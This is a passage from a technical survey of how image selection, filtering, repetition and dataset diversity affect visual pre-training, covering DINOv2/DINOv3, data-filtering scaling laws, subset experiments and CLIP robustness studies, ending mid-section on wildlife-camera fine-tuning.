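Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* that curation for DINOv2 and DINOv3 depends too heavily on benchmarks. Both projects retrieved images that resemble benchmark images and also added benchmark training images directly. Yang and colleagues accept that this produces strong scores but warn that the models may be fragile on images from other distributions.

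Pixio is a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images. Its developers collected 2 billion web images with MetaCLIP's method and found that product photographs and images full of text dominated. To reduce the product photographs, they first trained a model on the raw collection and recorded how badly it reconstructed each image. Each time the program draws an image with reconstruction loss $l$, it adds the image to the training set with probability $\min(1, l)$. A shoe on a white background is easy to reconstruct, so it is rarely added, while a crowded market usually is. Text is hard to reconstruct, so a separate filter targets images full of text by removing those with little variety of colour.

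This selection was compared with other sources by training the same type of network on 5 billion images in total, counting repeats. The depth test measures the error in estimating distances in indoor scenes, so lower scores are better.

| Training images | ImageNet, nearest neighbour (%) | Depth error | Segmentation, ADE20K | Segmentation, Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.3 million | 77.2 | 0.395 | 42.9 | 77.1 |
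| Full ImageNet, 13 million | 75.2 | 0.360 | 44.8 | 80.7 |
| YFCC100M, 99 million | 59.2 | 0.345 | 44.6 | 80.3 |
| Raw web images, 2 billion | 54.2 | 0.351 | 44.7 | 78.0 |
| Lightly curated web images | 59.5 | 0.321 | 46.8 | 80.2 |

The results support part of the objection, because the 1.3 million photographs of the 1,000-category ImageNet gave the best score on the ImageNet test and the worst on the other three. A high ImageNet score can therefore be a poor guide to other abilities. The results also show that curation can help without benchmark images, since the light selection improved on the raw web images in every column. Size alone helped little, as the raw collection had about 150 times as many images as the full ImageNet but was only slightly better at depth, equal on ADE20K and worse on Pascal VOC.

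There is less evidence that benchmark-centred curation makes models fragile. A Pixio model with 631 million parameters beat a DINOv3 model with 841 million at estimating indoor depth (an error of 0.268 against 0.320) and on robot tasks (an average score of 78.4 against 75.3). But the two models were also trained with different methods, and DINOv3 did better on ImageNet with a linear classifier.

When models learned to estimate depth from artificial scenes, Pixio did worse on the driving dataset KITTI than DINOv2 and DINOv3. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the street photographs in DINOv2's training data. But Pixio did better than both when they froze the networks and trained only the final part on KITTI itself. If the street photographs were the main reason for the gap, DINOv2 should have kept its advantage in this second test.

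### Broad web images and larger models

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the Web-SSL project in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*. They used DINOv2's method to train vision models on 2 billion images from MetaCLIP's collection, without the captions. They then connected each frozen vision model to the same language model and tested it on 16 sets of questions about images.

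Average scores rose steadily as the vision network trained on the web collection grew from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. When the team trained networks of 1, 2 and 3 billion parameters on ImageNet instead, the scores were lower and did not improve with size. Larger networks evidently need more images or more varied ones than ImageNet provides, but the experiment can't show which, because the web collection is both about 1,500 times larger and far more varied.

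Siméoni and colleagues cite Fan and colleagues' work as an example of scaling without curation. This is misleading, because MetaCLIP had already searched the captions for a long list of concepts and reduced the number of examples of common ones. Fan and colleagues leave uncurated data to future work.

They also ran a more controlled test. They kept only some of the images but trained each 2-billion-parameter model on 2 billion images, counting repeats.

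| Images kept | Average score | Text and charts | Average of the other three categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50.8 | 26.8 | 58.8 |
| Any text visible (50.3%) | 53.4 | 33.2 | 60.1 |
| Charts, tables and documents (1.3%) | 53.7 | 40.4 | 58.1 |

The smallest set had about 26 million images, each repeated about 77 times during training. Training on it gave the highest average score, even though it was much less varied than the full collection. The whole gain came from questions about text and charts, which count for a quarter of the average, while scores in the other categories fell slightly overall. The set of images with any visible text is a better example of general improvement, because it also raised the score on questions that require knowledge by 4.6 points.

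### When data, objective and model size change together

Comparisons between finished models are harder to interpret. Fan and colleagues' largest model had about six times as many parameters as DINOv2 and was trained on 14 times as many images. At the same image resolution, it scored higher than DINOv2 on questions about images (59.9 versus 47.9), but it scored lower on ADE20K segmentation with a linear classifier (42.6 versus 49.0).

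DINOv2 trained on images chosen to resemble those in ADE20K, but this is a doubtful explanation because random images did slightly better than curated ones on that test in Oquab and colleagues' own comparison. Another explanation is long training. Siméoni and colleagues found that segmentation got worse after about 200,000 steps while ImageNet accuracy kept rising, and that the decline was more severe for a network with 7 billion parameters. They corrected it with *Gram anchoring*, which changes the objective so that the similarities between parts of an image stay close to those in an earlier version of the network. This requires no new images.

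DINOv2 reached 86.5% accuracy on ImageNet, 4.2 points above the best earlier self-supervised model in Oquab and colleagues' comparison. That earlier model had been trained on the full ImageNet. Controlled tests by Oquab and colleagues help separate the causes of the improvement. Changing only the training procedure, with a network of the earlier model's size, raised accuracy from 82.3% to 84.5%. Replacing the full ImageNet with the curated collection, with their largest network, changed accuracy from 85.9% to 85.8%. The new collection therefore did not contribute to the improvement on ImageNet, although it did improve results on species and landmarks.

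LingBot-Vision, released in July 2026, has about as many parameters as DINOv2 and trained on a similar number of similarly chosen images. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* describes how the model's developers used DINOv2's retrieval method to select most of its 161 million training images from 2 billion web images. LingBot-Vision had a 20% lower error than DINOv2 in estimating indoor depth (0.296 against 0.372) and scored 53.5 on ADE20K, compared with 49.5 for DINOv2. Most of this improvement must come from how the developers trained the model.

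Their main change was to add edge prediction to the training task. The teacher network predicts where the edges of objects lie, and the program hides those parts of the image from the student, which must predict the position and direction of each edge. In a test with the same ImageNet training data and the same network, this reduced the depth error by about 7%, from 0.474 to 0.443. Hiding the edges without adding the prediction task did not help. The developers also used Gram anchoring and a longer phase of training on large images, which may account for some of the remaining difference from DINOv2.

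LingBot-Vision had a lower error for indoor depth than the 7-billion-parameter version of DINOv3 (0.296 against 0.309) and a higher segmentation score on Pascal VOC. It did worse than DINOv3 on KITTI, ADE20K and ImageNet.

These results show that a model can reach such scores on some tasks without 1.7 billion images, but not how much the extra images helped DINOv3 or would help LingBot-Vision. Measuring those effects would take four training runs with networks of the same size, one for each combination of objective and collection. Training at DINOv3's scale takes so much computation that researchers would probably have to run the comparison with smaller networks, which may benefit less from the larger collection.

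## Experiments that vary the training budget and repetition

With a fixed training budget, a stricter filter means more repetition. If $C$ is the budget and $U$ the number of different images, the model processes each image $R = C/U$ times on average. The model usually learns less from a repeated image than from a new one. A better selection can therefore lose its advantage as training goes on, and the best share of a pool to keep may depend on how long the model will train. Experiments with a single budget can't detect this. According to *Filter Like You Test*, most filters on DataComp keep the best 15 to 20% of the pool, so the model trains on each pair only five to seven times.

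### A filter that wins early and loses later

In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Sachin Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP models on data from DataComp's pool of 128 million image-text pairs, with budgets of 32, 64, 128 and 640 million examples. They measured average zero-shot accuracy on 18 tests, excluding tests on which models of this size do no better than guessing. One of their filters followed LAION's caption-match rule and kept about a tenth of the pool.

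At a budget of 128 million examples, accuracy was 7.5 points higher with the filtered pairs than with the whole pool. The lead shrank with longer training, and beyond about 450 million examples the whole pool gave higher accuracy. By then the model had processed each filtered pair about 35 times, compared with 3.5 times for each pair when training on the whole pool.

However, the raw pool had overtaken only one strict filter, and looser filters kept their advantage longer. Goyal and colleagues kept different shares of the pool, chosen by how well the captions matched the images. After training on 32 million examples, the strictest selections were best and keeping 40% was worst. At 640 million, the order reversed. The number of passes through each selection helps explain the reversal.

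| Share kept | Pairs | Passes at 32 million | Passes at 128 million | Passes at 640 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.8 million | 2.5 | 10 | 50 |
| 20% | 25.6 million | 1.3 | 5 | 25 |
| 30% | 38.4 million | 0.8 | 3.3 | 17 |
| 40% | 51.2 million | 0.6 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 100% | 128 million | 0.3 | 1 | 5 |

A model that sees 32 million examples in training can't get through the best 40% of the pairs even once, so lower-scoring pairs only take the place of better ones. When it sees 640 million, counting repeats, a lower-scoring pair takes the place of the fiftieth showing of a high-scoring one.

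### A law for examples that lose value

Goyal and colleagues turned this into a scaling law in which the value of an example decays. They start from the usual power law, $y = a\,n^{b} + d$, where $y$ is the error, $n$ is the number of examples processed so far and $b$ is negative. Leaving out the constant $d$, the slope of the curve is

$$\frac{dy}{dn} = \frac{b\,y}{n}.$$

They call $b$ the *utility* of the data. At any moment in training, $y$ and $n$ are the same whichever example comes next, so the pool with the more negative $b$ gives the larger improvement.

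If $b$ stays constant during a pass, rearranging the slope to $dy/y = b\,dn/n$ and integrating from $n_1$ to $n_2$ gives

$$y_2 = y_1\left(\frac{n_2}{n_1}\right)^{b}.$$

Goyal and colleagues assume that utility shrinks by the same factor from each pass to the next. With a half-life of $\tau$ passes, its value in pass $k$ is

$$b_k = b\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{(k-1)/\tau}.$$

Multiplying the effects of successive passes and restoring $d$ gives the error after $k$ passes:

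$$y = d + a\,N^{b_1} \times 2^{b_2} \times 1.5^{b_3} \times \dots \times \left(\frac{k}{k-1}\right)^{b_k},$$

where $N$ is the number of examples in one pass. The second pass doubles the total number processed, the third raises it by half and the tenth by only a ninth. Later passes therefore help less for two reasons. Each adds proportionally less to the total, and its examples have a lower utility.

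To measure $b$ and $\tau$, the team ranked the pool with T-MARS, a method that hides text in the image before scoring the caption, so that a caption can't score well just by repeating the printed words. They split the best 40% into four groups of 12.8 million pairs and trained models on each group for two to ten passes. On ImageNet, $b$ ranged from −0.18 for the best group to −0.10 for the worst.

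Repeating the best group becomes no better than starting on the worst one when

$$0.18\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{k/\tau} = 0.10, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{k}{\tau} = \log_2 1.8 \approx 0.85 ,$$

where $k$ is now the number of repeats. The utility of the best group therefore falls below the worst group's first-pass value after about 0.85 half-lives. In the fitted curves this happened after the fourth pass, which implies a half-life of roughly 3.5 to 4.7 passes.

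Accuracy crosses over much later than utility because a model trained on the better pairs builds a lead in the first few passes, and a model trained on more varied but weaker data needs many examples to catch up. The raw pool therefore overtook the LAION-style filter after about 35 passes rather than four or five.

Goyal and colleagues interpret the half-life as a measure of diversity, because a model should take longer to learn all it can from a varied set. The lower-scoring groups had the shortest half-lives, so by this measure they were less diverse as well as lower in quality. But the team did not compare the content of the images, and other things could also shorten a half-life, such as captions so unrelated to their pictures that a model can only memorise them.

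### Predicting the best share to keep

To use the law for choosing a filter, a curator has to know what happens when groups of different quality are combined. Suppose training alternates between examples from two groups with utilities $b_1$ and $b_2$. Starting from error $y_0$ after $n_0$ examples, one example from each group changes the error to

$$y_2 \approx y_0\left(1+\frac{1}{n_0}\right)^{b_1+b_2} \approx y_0\left(1+\frac{2}{n_0}\right)^{(b_1+b_2)/2}.$$

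The mixture therefore behaves like a single group with the average utility. Goyal and colleagues also argue that combining $p$ groups of equal size multiplies each half-life by $p$, so the utility of the mixture in pass $k$ is

$$b_{\text{mix}}^{(k)} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} b_i\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{(k-1)/(p\,\tau_i)} .$$

The half-life is longer because CLIP training compares each image only with the captions in its batch. A pool of $N$ pairs allows $N^2$ comparisons, but one pass with batches of $B$ pairs makes only $NB$ of them. Making them all takes about $N/B$ passes, which grows in proportion to the size of the pool. To check this, the team multiplied the half-life by different powers of $p$, and the first power fitted best.

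For example, suppose the best and worst groups both have a half-life of four passes. With 51.2 million examples, a model can make four passes through the best group alone or two passes through both groups. In the next pass, the utility is $-0.18 \times 0.5 = -0.09$ for the best group and $-0.14 \times 0.84 \approx -0.12$ for the mixture. The mixture now improves the model more per example, although the model trained on the best group alone may still perform better.

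From the four groups' fitted values alone, the law predicted that ImageNet accuracy would be best when keeping 10% of the data up to about 100 million examples, 20% from there to 350 million, and 30% beyond that. Models trained on the combined groups came close to the predicted curves, even though the team had not used these models for fitting. The law also matched the errors of the much larger CLIP models that Cherti and colleagues had trained on up to 34 billion examples.

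Using the law for a much larger pool is riskier. Every run on DataComp used batches of 4,096 pairs, and CLIP's results depend on batch size. If half-lives grow with the pool, a strict filter applied to a pool ten times larger would stay useful for about ten times as many passes. The reversal at 35 passes would then be typical only of small pools, a possibility that Goyal and colleagues acknowledge. The law also uses the same constant $a$ for every group, so curves with different exponents always meet at $n = 1$, and the predictions depend on whether $n$ counts single examples or millions of them.

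### More images or more passes

Those experiments change quality and repetition together. Hammoud and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the number of different images by training self-supervised networks on random subsets of a dataset while keeping the training budget fixed. They measured diversity as $D = N/C$, where $N$ is the number of different images and $C$ is the total number processed in training, counting repeats. $D$ is therefore the inverse of the number of passes through the data.

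The first experiments tested seven self-supervised methods with a budget of 50 million image showings. All seven did better with more distinct images, both on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 100,000 small pictures. With SimCLR, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 38.0% with 5,000 images, 50.1% with 25,000 and 58.6% with 50,000. Reaching the budget with the smallest set required 10,000 passes, far more than usual. On Tiny ImageNet, going from 10,000 to 50,000 images added 11.9 points, but doubling to 100,000 added only 1.1.

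The next experiment started with 65,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet categories and added 65,000 more images, keeping the training budget the same. The added images came from ImageNet, web searches or an image generator, and showed either the same 100 categories or other things. Images of the same categories raised accuracy on those categories, and web photographs worked almost as well as ImageNet's own (0.2 points lower with SimCLR). Images of other things lowered SimCLR's accuracy by about a point from the original 72.3%. Both kinds of addition doubled $D$, so this measure can't predict whether new images will help.

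Hammoud and colleagues then compared ImageNet with 98 million Flickr photographs from YFCC100M. The training budget was 98 million images, counting repeats, which allowed one pass through the Flickr photographs or 77 through ImageNet. The table gives the percentage accuracy of linear classifiers that use the features of a 50-layer network trained with SimCLR.

| Training images | Passes | ImageNet | Cars | Flowers | Pets | Scenes | Food |
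|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 128,000 | 770 | 56.9 | 43.0 | 82.3 | 73.9 | 45.4 | 59.9 |
| ImageNet, 1.28 million | 77 | 64.5 | 46.4 | 84.6 | 79.5 | 48.8 | 68.0 |
| Flickr, 98 million | 1 | 57.3 | 37.2 | 76.6 | 58.9 | 50.1 | 62.1 |

Even a tenth of ImageNet, repeated 770 times, did better than the Flickr photographs on cars, flowers and pets. The Flickr photographs did better only on scenes. By two measures of the distance between datasets, they were also closer than ImageNet to the scene photographs, while ImageNet was closer on the other tasks. This fits the team's conclusion that more distinct images help only when they resemble the downstream task. The result for scenes is weak evidence, though, because a vision transformer did equally well or slightly better on them after training on ImageNet.

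The comparison still changes both the source and the number of images. A cleaner test used random subsets containing 0.1% to 100% of the Flickr photographs, with the same training budget. Accuracy on ImageNet levelled off as the subsets grew, so collecting more Flickr photographs would not have closed the gap at this budget.

The training budget mattered a great deal. Hammoud and colleagues trained networks on three subsets of ImageNet with MoCo v3, another contrastive method, and then tripled the number of image showings.

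| ImageNet images | 50-layer network, 98 million showings | 50-layer network, 294 million | Transformer, 98 million | Transformer, 294 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 58.1 | 57.4 | 57.9 | 56.9 |
| 640,000 | 65.4 | 69.8 | 67.2 | 71.9 |
| 1.28 million | 65.9 | 71.4 | 68.8 | 74.9 |

Tripling the budget slightly lowered accuracy with the smallest subset, so the subset had already reached its ceiling. Doubling the dataset from 640,000 images raised the 50-layer network's accuracy by 0.5 points at the smaller budget and 1.6 at the larger one. The transformer's gain rose from 1.6 to 3.0 points. A short experiment would therefore underestimate the value of the larger dataset, as with Cherti and colleagues' CLIP models.

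### When a small random subset beats the whole pool

ImageNet's makers chose its photographs to differ from one another. Satellite images and video frames repeat the same places and scenes far more often, so leaving some out should do less harm. In *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*, Barseghyan and colleagues tested this on seven datasets. They used iBOT, which combines self-distillation with the prediction of hidden patches, and training budgets of up to 400 million image showings. They averaged the frozen networks' accuracy over several downstream tasks.

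The table compares random subsets with the full pool at the same budget, using nearest neighbours. A positive figure means the subset did better.

| Dataset | Full pool | Share kept | Budget, in showings | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxar, satellite images | 51.2 million | 1.5% | 200 million | +3.11 |
| SATLAS, satellite images | 11.0 million | 6.25% | 300 million | +1.13 |
| Ego4D, first-person video | 38.4 million | 6.25% | 400 million | +1.10 |
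| YFCC15M, Flickr photographs | 14.8 million | 6.25% | 50 million | +1.44 |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | about 50% | 20 million | +0.93 |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | about 50% | 100 million | −4.65 |

The number of images made little difference on Waymo and nuPlan, two collections of driving images, though the smallest nuPlan subsets tended to do slightly worse at larger budgets. By 400 million showings, the small Flickr subset had lost its advantage, and all the Flickr sets with at least a quarter of the images scored within half a point of one another.

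The loss on ImageNet is larger than Hammoud and colleagues found in almost the same comparison. They also halved ImageNet at a budget of about 100 million showings and trained the same type of transformer, but lost only 1.2 points with SimCLR and 1.6 with MoCo v3. Their training methods were different, and they used a linear classifier and a single test, so the loss from halving a dataset depends on more than the dataset and the budget.

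The satellite result is the most surprising. At 200 million showings, the network trained on the random subset had processed each image about 270 times, while the network trained on the full pool had processed each image about four times. Repetition can't explain why the full pool did worse, because at 50 million showings the full-pool network had not yet repeated any image and was already 1.9 points behind.

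The next table gives average accuracy on the satellite tasks, in percent. All the subsets contain 750,000 images.

| Maxar images | Nearest neighbour, 50 million showings | 200 million | 400 million | Linear classifier, 50 million showings | 200 million | 400 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 90.2 | 89.1 | 88.5 | 91.3 | 93.1 | 93.1 |
| Random subset | 92.0 | 92.2 | 92.1 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 93.8 |
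| Balanced by hierarchical clustering | 91.9 | 92.3 | 92.0 | 92.4 | 93.1 | 93.1 |
| Chosen for dissimilarity (DASSOT) | 92.0 | 92.8 | 92.3 | 92.1 | 93.2 | 93.3 |

With a linear classifier, the random subset's lead at 200 million showings was only 0.76 points. Between 50 and 400 million showings, the nearest-neighbour accuracy of the network trained on the full pool fell by 1.6 points, but its linear accuracy rose by 1.8. The network was evidently still learning useful features, but in a form less suited to the nearest-neighbour method.

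Even so, the subset saved computation on both tests. Its linear accuracy after 50 million showings was about the same as the full pool's after 100 million. On the nearest-neighbour test, it did better after 30 million than the full pool did at any budget. People who have to collect or store satellite images could apparently manage with far fewer.

Choosing the images carefully brought little further benefit. DASSOT sorts the images into clusters and, within each cluster, repeatedly adds the image least similar to those already chosen. From 50 million showings onwards, it matched random selection or beat it by up to 0.6 points with nearest neighbours, but did 0.5 to 1.0 points worse with a linear classifier. Selecting the images that scored best on NIQE, a measure of technical quality, gave results within about a quarter of a point of random selection at 50 and 100 million showings. These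 results support using fewer images, but they don't support the idea that the images must be especially varied.

Barseghyan and colleagues suggest that a small random subset may leave out images that do not help with the downstream tasks. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a random sample leaves out helpful and unhelpful images in the same proportion. They also changed the number of images and how often each was repeated at the same time, so they can't tell which change was responsible.

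Each configuration had only one training run, and the results at different budgets are not independent because the longer runs continued from earlier points in the shorter ones. The satellite advantage is still probably real. With 100 million showings it was 2.1 points for a smaller network and 4.0 for a larger one, and it also appeared with DINOv2's training method, though at only 0.9 points. The gains of about a point on SATLAS and Ego4D are less certain, because the team compared several subsets and training was unstable in many of the longest SATLAS runs.

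Self-supervised networks may tolerate so much repetition partly because the program crops and recolours an image differently each time. The team tested this by switching off the colour changes and blurring. This lowered accuracy after 100 million showings from 92.5% to 89.1%, but accuracy still rose slightly with further training, to 89.7% after 400 million. Cropping and hidden patches still varied the images, so the test doesn't show how well a network would tolerate exact repeats.

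### Laws that allow for repetition

Barseghyan and colleagues tested whether a few short runs can predict how many images a long run needs. They fitted four formulas to their short runs and checked the predictions against the longer ones. The simplest formula depends only on the budget, so it gives every subset the same prediction.

The second comes from research on language models and replaces the number of different images with an effective number,

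$$U_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + \tau\left(1 - e^{-(R-1)/\tau}\right)\right].$$

Here $\tau$ sets how quickly repeats lose their value, though it is not a half-life. If $\tau = 10$, a million images shown 11 times each count as 7.3 million, and further repetition can never raise that above 11 million.

In this formula, further repetition can become useless but never harmful. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that language models get worse after too many repeats, and added a penalty for this. Barseghyan and colleagues adapted this as their third formula. That formula still can't account for the satellite result, because it never predicts that the smaller set will do better at a given budget.

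Their own formula can. It predicts accuracy as

$$\hat{y} = L - \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}} - D\,[\log(1+U)]^{\beta}\,[\log(1+R)]^{\gamma},$$

with $C$ and $U$ in millions. $L$ is a ceiling, the second term shrinks as the budget grows, and the third is a penalty that depends on how the budget is divided between new images and repeats. ($D$ is a fitted constant here, not diversity.) To see how a smaller set can win, take $\beta = \gamma = 1$ and a budget of 200 million. For the full satellite pool, the two logarithms multiply to about 6.3. For the random subset they multiply to about 3.1, so its penalty is half as large.

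The table compares this formula's average prediction error for the longer runs with that of the simplest formula, in percentage points of nearest-neighbour accuracy.

| Dataset | Budget only | Budget, images and repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Maxar | 1.16 | 0.93 |
| SATLAS | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Ego4D | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Waymo | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| nuPlan | 0.28 | 2.00 |
| YFCC15M | 1.29 | 2.24 |
| ImageNet | 5.07 | 9.48 |

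The new formula was the best of the four on the first three datasets, but only by small margins. On nuPlan, YFCC15M and ImageNet it was much worse than the simplest formula. With linear classifiers, it was best only on Ego4D.

On ImageNet, this formula had fitted the short runs best, with an error of 0.8 points compared with 2.3 for the simplest formula. Small subsets of ImageNet look good early in training and fall behind later, so a formula that closely fits the early results is likely to extrapolate the wrong pattern. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues warned about this problem when they argued for judging scaling laws by their predictions. The formula also can't hold for very small sets. If $D$ and $\beta$ are positive, the penalty approaches zero as $U$ does, which would make a handful of images the best choice.

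### Evidence from language models

Researchers have studied the same trade-off in language models over a wider range of training compute. The results are only indirect evidence about vision, partly because language models usually train on exact repeats, while image models train on altered copies.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked whether filtering helps when computation is unlimited. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the raw sample eventually gave better results than every filtered version. Larger models could also learn something from documents whose words were in random order.

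When a billion-parameter model was trained on a sample of 670 million tokens, raw data needed about one pass to overtake data selected by a standard filter. It needed three passes at 2 billion tokens and ten at 10 billion. For the whole archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that raw data would overtake filtered data at about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. They expect filtering to remain important wherever computation is limited.

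The best filter also becomes looser well before that point. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that the best share of the text to keep rose from 3% at $10^{20}$ operations to 30% at $10^{23}$, in proportion to the fourth root of the computation. No text was repeated in these runs, so repetition can't be the only reason the best filter becomes looser. Larger models also seem to learn better from noisy text. Goyal and colleagues used one size of network for their DataComp experiments, so they could not have observed this effect.

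If the fourth-root rule held all the way to 100%, filtering would stop helping at about $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations, roughly 1/25,000 of the number Mohri and colleagues project. The two studies used different pools and filters, and the power law may well fail near 100%. Still, a gap this large is a reason not to rely on either projection.

Other results favour strict filtering. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025), ten passes through a filtered set gave better results than one pass through the set it came from, which was ten times larger. This required stronger *weight decay*, which discourages memorisation by pulling the model's parameters towards zero during training. For a model with 12.6 billion parameters, doubling weight decay raised the score after ten passes from 0.489 to 0.523. Training on the same number of filtered tokens without repetition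 would have given 0.550. The researchers warn that strict filtering may perform worse when data is much scarcer than computation.

Lovelace and colleagues found that the penalty for repetition grows with model size and shrinks with the amount of distinct text. Very strong weight decay reduced the penalty by about 70%. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) offers one reason why model size matters. A document and its translation are different examples to a small model, but a more capable model learns much the same thing from both, so the same collection can be less diverse for a large model than for a small one.

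Filtering may also change how steeply results improve with more data, as Hestness and colleagues had suggested it might. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained more than 2,000 language models on 23 versions of web text and found that filtering and rewriting changed both the exponents and the other constants of the scaling laws. Stricter filtering did not always improve them, and the methods ranked differently at different scales of training.

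The findings about weight decay suggest that the point at which a filter loses its advantage depends on the training settings. Goyal and colleagues do not report adjusting weight decay for filters that required more repetition, and Barseghyan and colleagues used the same settings for every subset of a dataset. If the settings were chosen for each level of repetition, a strict image filter might keep its advantage for more than 35 passes, and halving ImageNet might lower accuracy by less than 4.65 points.

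## Robustness to unfamiliar images and coverage of under-represented places

Most of the results so far are average scores on standard tests such as ImageNet. Two models with the same average can differ greatly on drawings, objects photographed from odd angles, or photographs from countries that supply few web images. One would most expect a varied training set to help with images like these.

### Measuring robustness

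Models that do better on ordinary test images usually do better on unfamiliar ones too. *Effective robustness* removes this effect. Researchers take many models trained on ImageNet and fit a curve $\beta$ that predicts accuracy on a set of unfamiliar images, $\text{acc}_2$, from accuracy on ordinary ones, $\text{acc}_1$. The effective robustness of any other model is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

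$$\rho = \text{acc}_2 - \beta(\text{acc}_1).$$

ImageNetV2, for example, is a test set built by repeating ImageNet's collection procedure. ImageNet-trained models typically score about 12 points lower on it than on ImageNet, while OpenAI's CLIP models score only 6 points lower. A CLIP model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet therefore gets about 69% on ImageNetV2. The curve predicts 63%, so the model's effective robustness is 6 points. An ImageNet-trained model with 81% on ImageNet would also get about 69% on ImageNetV2, but its effective robustness would be zero.

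Other test sets differ more from ImageNet. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings, and ObjectNet contains photographs of everyday objects against unusual backgrounds and from unusual viewpoints.

Training models on random subsets of one dataset changes their accuracy but leaves them on the same curve, so the measure is useful for comparing datasets of different sizes.

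### What makes CLIP robust

CLIP differs from an ordinary classifier in several ways that might each explain its robustness. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five: the number of training images, the choice of images, the captions used in training, the written category names used in testing, and the contrastive training method. Results for random subsets had already provided evidence against the number of images, so they tested the other four.

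To test whether captions improve robustness, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one set of models on the images with this text and another on the same images with ordinary category labels. In both sets, accuracy on unfamiliar images rose with standard test accuracy along roughly the same curve, and neither set came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness, which is accuracy on unfamiliar images beyond what standard test accuracy predicts.

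They then removed nearly all the language from a dataset that does make CLIP robust, 15 million Flickr photographs from YFCC100M. They pre-trained a network on the images alone with SimCLR, then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million photographs whose text named exactly one ImageNet category. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the unfamiliar test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. The two models had similar effective robustness.

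The last two explanations also failed. Rewording the category names in more than a hundred ways affected accuracy, but any gain in effective robustness was no larger than mixing the model's answers with random guesses would give. Models trained on ImageNet with contrastive methods had little or no effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes from a more diverse training distribution. But they did not measure diversity, and Flickr photographs differ from ImageNet's in other ways. ImageNet's makers searched for pictures of particular categories and had people check them, while Flickr users upload whatever they like. The experiments are good evidence that robustness depends on which images a model trains on, but they do not establish that diversity is the cause.

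### Mixing sources

*Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested whether combining several data sources gives a more robust model than any one of them, as it should if variety is what matters. The study trained CLIP models on six sources of 5 to 15 million image-text pairs each: Flickr, Reddit, Wikipedia, Shutterstock, LAION and another collection of web pages.

No source was the most robust on every test. Shutterstock was best for sketches and Reddit for ObjectNet, while all six sources gave the same curve on ImageNetV2. Mixing 7.5 million pairs from Flickr with 7.5 million from LAION gave a curve between those of the two sources, as did using all 30 million available pairs. Changing the proportions moved the curve smoothly from one source's to the other's. An equal mixture of all six sources was less robust on each test than the best single source for that test.

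Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a simple problem in which a linear classifier has to separate two categories. In each source and each test set, the categories lie on opposite sides of the origin along some direction, with random noise added. A classifier trained on a source approximately learns that source's direction, $\theta$. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the directions for the ordinary and the unfamiliar test, and let $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ measure how clearly the categories stand out from the noise in each. When there are many inputs and examples, the accuracies satisfy

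$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_2)}{\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_1)} = \frac{\rho_2\cos(\theta_2,\theta)}{\rho_1\cos(\theta_1,\theta)} .$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Adding training examples raises both accuracies, but the number of examples cancels from the ratio. This reproduces the finding that random subsets stay on one curve.

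Suppose the two tests are equally noisy and their directions are 60 degrees apart. A source aligned with the ordinary test has a ratio of $\cos 60° / \cos 0° = 0.5$. A source halfway between the tests has a ratio of 1, so it does equally well on both. The classifier learns the average of the two sources' directions, so an equal mixture points 15 degrees from the ordinary test and has a ratio of $\cos 45° / \cos 15°$, or about 0.73. Because of this averaging, a mixture cannot be more robust than its better source.

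The experimental results were much like those of the simple problem, even though a large network could learn separate features for drawings and photographs instead of one average direction. Averaging the outputs of two CLIP models trained on separate sources gave the same curve as training one model on the mixture, so developers can predict a mixture's robustness without training a model on it.

However, the best single source changes from test to test. As in Cole and colleagues' mixing experiment, a mixture can still suit someone who cannot predict which images the model will handle, because it does better than the worst source on each test. Adding sources therefore helps more with avoiding a bad choice of source than with improving robustness.

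### Wildlife cameras

These tests of CLIP are all zero-shot, but many users fine-tune a pre-trained network on their own data and then apply it somewhere new. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, using iWildCam, a set of photographs of 182 kinds of animal taken by automatic cameras. They fine-tuned networks on about 130,000 photographs and tested them on new photographs from the same cameras and from cameras in other places.

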